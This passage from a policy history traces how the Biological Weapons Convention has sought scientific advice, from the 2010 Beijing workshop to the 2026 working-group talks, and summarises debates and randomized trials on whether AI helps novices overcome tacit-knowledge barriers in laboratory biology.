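The third trend, the convergence of biology and chemistry, raised a different legal issue because the two fields have separate weapons treaties. Chemists were getting better at making molecules that previously came only from living things, and biologists had engineered yeast to make a precursor of a malaria drug.

Toxins and bioregulators lie between classic chemical and biological weapons. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, and bioregulators are natural substances, such as hormones, that control processes in the body. The National Research Council expected scientists to discover more of both and to understand them better. Arms control experts had worried for years that bioregulators could be misused, although gaps in knowledge and other practical difficulties limited the danger.

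Both treaties cover toxins, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has declaration and verification rules for any of them, and those rules apply to two listed toxins. The committee wanted a better understanding of the overlap between the treaties as a first step, and did not claim that they needed to change. An advisory panel to the OPCW reached a similar view in 2011 and suggested that experts on the two treaties hold joint technical reviews.

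Convergence also made it harder to decide whom to ask for advice. The committee noted that many biologists thought synthetic biology's products were things they already made, while engineers emphasised that the process was new. A panel of only biologists or only engineers could miss what the other group would notice.

### How much does skill still matter?

If obstacles to science also hinder misuse, it matters which ones remain once people can buy kits and read research online. Tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, was one that might remain.

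The National Research Council cited several scholars who considered tacit knowledge a serious barrier. Kathleen Vogel studied the 2002 synthesis of a virus, which had alarmed security experts. The committee reported her conclusion that others could not duplicate the experiment because it required too much tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel studied the Soviet weapons programme, where facilities with different management and research cultures got different results. Jonathan Suk and colleagues argued that successful technology also depends on institutional memory, social circumstances and luck.

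Other writers, including Gautam Mukunda, Markus Schmidt and Jonathan Tucker, had discussed "de-skilling", in which new tools let less experienced people do work that used to require an expert. Examples include kits and the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, which publishes videos of laboratory techniques because written descriptions often leave out what a newcomer needs to see. A study of biotechnology and drug companies found that star scientists became less important as knowledge of the field spread.

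These views conflict less than they first appear to. A kit can help someone complete a routine procedure, but that person may not know what to do if the procedure fails. The barrier can also fall for specialists while remaining high for everyone else. Terence Taylor's example of viruses synthesised in two weeks makes it hard to believe that nobody could repeat the 2002 work, but it is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do.

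The committee said it had no answer and that the subject needed more study. This was reasonable, since the evidence it cited was mostly case studies. These studies could show that skill had mattered in particular projects, but not how much a new tool would help a beginner.

### Testing AI on beginners

Researchers have since run experiments that address this more directly, because AI systems became very good at answering biology questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). But someone who gets a correct answer still has to put it into practice.

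*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small early pilot that compared two groups of people with no laboratory experience, one with ChatGPT and the internet and the other with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reports the largest trial so far. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups could use the internet. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

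The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records predicted the outcome. Both the forecasters and the researchers expected AI to roughly double the success rate.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
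|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The groups differed by one person. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

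Two other results bear on the old dispute. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which supports the idea that people learn some skills best by watching. In the internet-only group, 55% succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relied on hands-on skill, so at least some tacit knowledge was easier to acquire without a teacher than they had thought.

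AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

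The claim that AI supplied the explicit knowledge and the novices lacked the tacit kind is only partly true, as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) shows in a new analysis of the AI group's notebooks and conversations from the trial. For one task, participants first had to choose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those completed the task.

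That raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%. The 41% may be an overestimate, since people who made the right choices might also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, bad advice from AI clearly caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find a larger benefit. That seems likely, but better advice in a transcript is still indirect evidence about what people would do in a laboratory.

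Jia, Bostock and Mak, the researchers' colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that governments should not rely on inexperience to prevent misuse, because some forms of it require only basic skills. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate risk from AI in biology. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs disagrees, arguing that written instructions always need adapting to local equipment, materials and expertise, and that people who expect AI to remove the barrier define tacit knowledge too narrowly.

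New tools may narrow that gap by monitoring the work as it happens. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that junior scientists matched experts on one procedure after a week of training with AI goggles. But they were already scientists, and the result covers only one procedure. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that AI has so far helped working researchers less with laboratory experiments than with other parts of their job.

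The experiments also leave out much of what Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote about. Hong and colleagues gave each participant a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to obtain supplies, set up a facility or manage a team. In the Soviet programme, success or failure was associated with differences in organisation.

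## What did the treaty's members do with the advice?

The workshop's results began to reach diplomats in Geneva about five weeks after it ended. On 6 December 2010, as that year's meeting of States Parties began, the BWC Implementation Support Unit issued a four-page paper that described the conveners and listed the subjects of the talks. The unit also announced a side event, an optional session outside the formal proceedings, for the morning of 8 December, where some participants would have an hour to share their first impressions.

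The treaty had no regular agenda item for science between Review Conferences, so the unit filed the paper under that year's topic, help for a country after an alleged biological attack. The unit promised to give States Parties the workshop report when it was ready and to use it in preparing for the Seventh Review Conference.

The rapporteurs' summary came out in time for the Seventh Review Conference's preparatory meeting on 13 and 14 April 2011, which 93 States Parties attended. Delegates were there to settle the conference's agenda, rules of procedure and costs, so it was a poor place to start a debate about science. The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) does not mention the workshop in its account of the meeting. But delegates did ask the Implementation Support Unit for a background paper on new science, using information from governments and international organisations.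 This gave each government a reason to write down what it thought had changed since 2006.

The committee report followed in October, about two months before the conference opened on 5 December. That left officials little time to read it and change a national position.

### Who cited the workshop

The governments' replies appeared on 23 November as an addendum to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *New scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention* (2011). The United Kingdom cited the rapporteurs' summary twice, first as an example of work done to prepare for the conference, alongside papers by the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons. It then cited the summary to support a statement about new materials that help drugs reach their target. The UK did not cite the committee report there, perhaps because that report had come out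 only a few weeks earlier.

The UK also asked for more frequent reviews of science. It said the range and pace of relevant research made a comprehensive review in one paper "totally impractical". It pointed out that making a bacterial genome from chemicals had still seemed a future possibility in 2006, but Craig Venter's group had done it before the next Review Conference.

The UK said it had already called for more frequent reviews in its papers for earlier conferences, so that position can't have come from the workshop. The British government had also helped pay for the workshop. The clearest evidence that a government used the summary is therefore from the UK, which already knew about the project and agreed with its purpose.

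South Africa's paper also appears to draw on the workshop, though less obviously. It lists 12 fields that a review should cover, from bioinformatics, systems biology and synthetic biology to biosensors, vaccines and diagnostics. The fields are in nearly the same order as in the Beijing programme, and both documents use the phrase "aerosols and aerobiology". This is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as the workshop's organising committee had a South African member. But the paper does not cite the workshop, so the connection is only an inference.

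China, which had hosted the meeting, did not cite it either. Its paper was much more alarming than the committee report. China told the conference that some small groups and even individuals could already make deadly viruses, whereas the committee had said it did not know how far a lack of hands-on skill still prevented misuse. Germany thought states were more likely than other groups to misuse public genetic data, because the necessary testing took expertise, money and time.

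These governments were describing the same five years of research. They had no shared body to examine the evidence and judge which claims were sound. The background paper simply reproduced their views one after another.

### A standing board or a looser network?

In its fourth conclusion, the committee considered how States Parties could get scientific advice more regularly. The subject was outside its formal task, but its members expected the Review Conference to discuss it. They could not recommend an option, so they described the advantages and drawbacks of the main ones.

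One model was the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The head of the OPCW appoints its members and can give the board formal tasks. Members rotate and come from different regions. The board meets regularly and sets up temporary working groups on particular subjects. Such a board lets the same people follow a field for several years, and the organisation knows whom to ask.

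The National Research Council identified two problems with copying the OPCW's board. A board needs support staff, and it can become politicised. Staffing was a serious obstacle for the BWC, which had a secretariat of three. The two treaties also require different scientific advice. Much of the OPCW board's work is about improving verification, but the BWC has no verification system. Even the OPCW did not rely on its board alone, and had twice asked outside chemists for a broader view.

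The other approach was to keep consulting experts as needed, or to form working groups with bodies such as IAP and the scientific unions. States Parties could choose specialists for each question instead of relying on a fixed panel. The academies and unions also had a reputation for independence, and they could reach active researchers, teachers and journal publishers.

These bodies had little money or staff to spare, and many other priorities. The organisers of all four workshops on the two treaties, from Bergen to Beijing, had struggled to find funding and staff in time to contribute to the review conferences. The council thought a more regular process would need dedicated resources. So the looser approach was cheaper mainly because others were paying for it, and States Parties could not count on them to continue.

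The academies stood to gain from the looser approach, because it would have given them a continuing role. But the committee openly discussed the academies' weaknesses and did not claim that they could replace a board.

Its main suggestion was that States Parties first decide what they wanted the advice for. A broad review every few years can pick up unexpected developments but cannot go into much detail. A panel on one subject, such as tracing the source of an outbreak, can answer a specific question but may miss an important discovery in another field. Governments that wanted both breadth and detail would probably need more than one arrangement.

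The treaty's members also had to decide how much scientific disagreement they wanted to hear about. Researchers in 2006 and 2010 had sometimes disagreed about what was feasible, and the council warned that a broad consensus could hide such disagreements. But diplomats need advice they can understand and use. The council therefore saw an important role for government technical experts, who could explain the science to diplomats and the treaty to scientists.

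### What governments proposed

Several governments wanted more than a background paper every five years. India submitted a proposal for a "structured and systematic review" of science, according to UNODA's list of conference papers. The UK proposed a task group on science within a new intersessional programme, which would also discuss how to oversee new technologies. Australia, Japan and New Zealand submitted work on important developments and on areas to consider in future (Gandhi 2012).

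South Africa suggested that reviewers check each new technology against seven types of risk, using a list published by the Australian government. This would make reviews easier to compare over time, although a fixed list might not catch a new kind of problem.

In SIPRI's *Implications of Bioscience and Technology Advances for the BTWC* (2011), Caitríona McLeish of the University of Sussex argued that politics and the social setting of technology affect how the treaty works, and that both had changed drastically in 15 years. Convergence was also widening the range of science that counted as relevant. If she was right, a review that only listed new discoveries would miss much of what governments needed to know. McLeish and Ralf Trapp, a member of the Beijing committee, also argued for rethinking the review process in a journal article that year.

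Poland, whose academy chaired IAP's biosecurity group, submitted a paper on the convergence of biology and chemistry. But the subject was already familiar from the London workshop, so the paper's topic is weak evidence that the Beijing workshop influenced it.

### The decision of December 2011

Like earlier conferences, the Seventh Review Conference reaffirmed that Article I applied to all relevant scientific developments.

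The new element was a standing agenda item on science in the intersessional programme for 2012 to 2015. Experts and diplomats would now discuss recent developments every year, including their risks and benefits. The conference also chose a particular topic for each year:

| Year | Topic | Closest subjects in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Enabling technologies, including DNA sequencing and synthesis, bioinformatics and systems biology | Bioinformatics, systems biology and synthetic biology |
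| 2013 | Surveillance, detection, diagnosis and mitigation of disease | Biosensors, diagnostics and disease monitoring |
| 2014 | How microbes and toxins cause harm, and how the immune system responds | Virology and vaccines, in part |
| 2015 | Production, dispersal and delivery | Bioreactors, aerosols and drug-carrying materials |

Three of the four topics closely resemble parts of the Beijing programme. They also resemble headings in the UK's paper, such as "Delivery and dispersal" and "Biological production technologies". The Beijing organisers may have influenced the UK's headings, which may then have influenced the conference. It is just as possible that people who work on biological weapons tend to divide the subject this way, since any review has to cover how someone might make, spread or detect a weapon. The conference's decision does not credit the workshop, so the resemblance alone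 does not show that Beijing shaped the list.

Governments that had wanted a new body got much less than they asked for. The conference created neither a scientific board nor the task group that the UK had proposed. The yearly meetings covered science along with three other topics, including international cooperation and national laws. Delegates could discuss what they heard and record common understandings, but could not take binding decisions. The Implementation Support Unit still had only three staff to prepare the meetings and follow up on them.

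A yearly discussion was an improvement on one every five years. It dealt with the UK's complaint about frequency and gave visiting scientists a regular chance to speak. But it gave no one the job of assessing competing claims, such as China's and Germany's about who could misuse new techniques.

The conference also set up a database, run by the unit, to match countries that needed help with those that could offer it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Science, Technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention*, it covered equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful use. Such cooperation mattered greatly to many developing countries and later became closely tied to the negotiations on scientific advice.

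### From yearly topics to expert meetings

IAP and its partners held a follow-up workshop in Warsaw in September 2015 and published a report, again giving governments an independent account of the science before the Eighth Review Conference. The conference met in November 2016 but failed to agree on a new programme of work, and even the modest arrangement of 2011 lapsed.

States Parties agreed on a replacement at their meeting in December 2017. Under the plan, set out in a document of the BWC Meeting of Experts (2019), experts would meet for two days each year from 2018 to 2020 to discuss science. Separate meetings would cover subjects such as cooperation and national laws. The science meeting so had its own chair and agenda, and no longer shared its time with other subjects.

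The first of these meetings had genome editing as its special topic, six years after the experiment that turned CRISPR into a programmable tool. The pandemic delayed the 2020 meeting until 2021. Experts could still report only what they had discussed, which left it to governments to agree on what the discussions meant.

### The 2022 working group

In late 2022, the Ninth Review Conference finally tried to build something permanent. It set up a working group to strengthen the convention "in all its aspects", according to the decision reproduced in the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group's seven subjects included verification, which governments had not seriously negotiated since the talks collapsed in 2001.

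The conference also decided that the treaty should have two new mechanisms, one to review science and the other to support international cooperation. It left the working group to recommend how to set them up. The Implementation Support Unit gained a fourth staff member.

In 2024, while governments were still negotiating the design of a scientific advisory body for the treaty, IAP held a proof-of-concept meeting to try out how such a body might work. The negotiations made this a more direct contribution than the Beijing workshop had been.

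By August 2026 they had agreed on much of that design. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, describes the negotiations in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The draft combines features of the two approaches that the Beijing committee compared:

- A Review Group would discuss scientific topics and report to States Parties every year.
- A Reporting Committee would have appointed members, with a procedure for replacing anyone who left.
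- Temporary working groups could study particular subjects for a limited time.
- Experts would act as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

Each Review Conference would receive a compilation of the previous five years' reports. According to a United Nations transcript of the August session, the conference would also examine the mechanism's work and decide whether to renew its mandate. The mechanism would therefore be less secure than the OPCW's board, because States Parties would have to keep agreeing to renew it.

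### Why it has taken so long

The committee's two worries about a board, politics and money, both came up in the August talks. Delegates disagreed about how to word the requirement for experts from different regions, and only the United States did not join a consensus. They also debated what should happen if an expert failed to declare a conflict of interest, and whether the government that nominated the expert should share the blame. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, thought the risk to an expert's reputation was a real deterrent.

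Negotiators agreed that States Parties could meet informally to replace a member of the Reporting Committee, which would save the cost of a formal meeting. That cost is small by the standards of arms control, so the agreement suggests that the new body, too, would have to work on a tight budget.

Much of the work in August also took place in parallel groups, so some countries with only one person available could not follow every discussion about how to provide scientific advice. The Beijing committee had hoped that such advice would help more States Parties take a full part in the treaty.

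The hardest disputes were political rather than scientific. Because the two mechanisms are politically linked, delegates have tried to make their founding texts parallel. Countries that import biological equipment want to be able to challenge refusals to sell it to them, while exporting countries want to keep control of those decisions. This is the old tension between Articles III and X. The United States also opposed letting donors that are not States Parties, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund.

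The working group operates by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Guthrie reported broad support for the draft but said Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

When the August session ended, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, by the secretariat's count (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). The talks may be further from success than that figure suggests, because the agreed paragraphs bind nobody until States Parties accept the whole report, and the remaining ones include some of the most contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one the whole process "risks imploding".

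Guthrie said some of the work could move to the 1925 Geneva Protocol if the talks failed. Advice on investigating an alleged attack would fit there, because the protocol deals with the use of biological weapons. It has no equivalent of the convention's Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance a science mechanism against one for cooperation. But without a cooperation mechanism, some developing countries would lose a major reason to support the plan.

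The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to finish their work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them in a video message that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If the delegates agree on a report, it will go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. The group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants that conference to be able to put the decisions into effect immediately, because the next one is not due until 2032.
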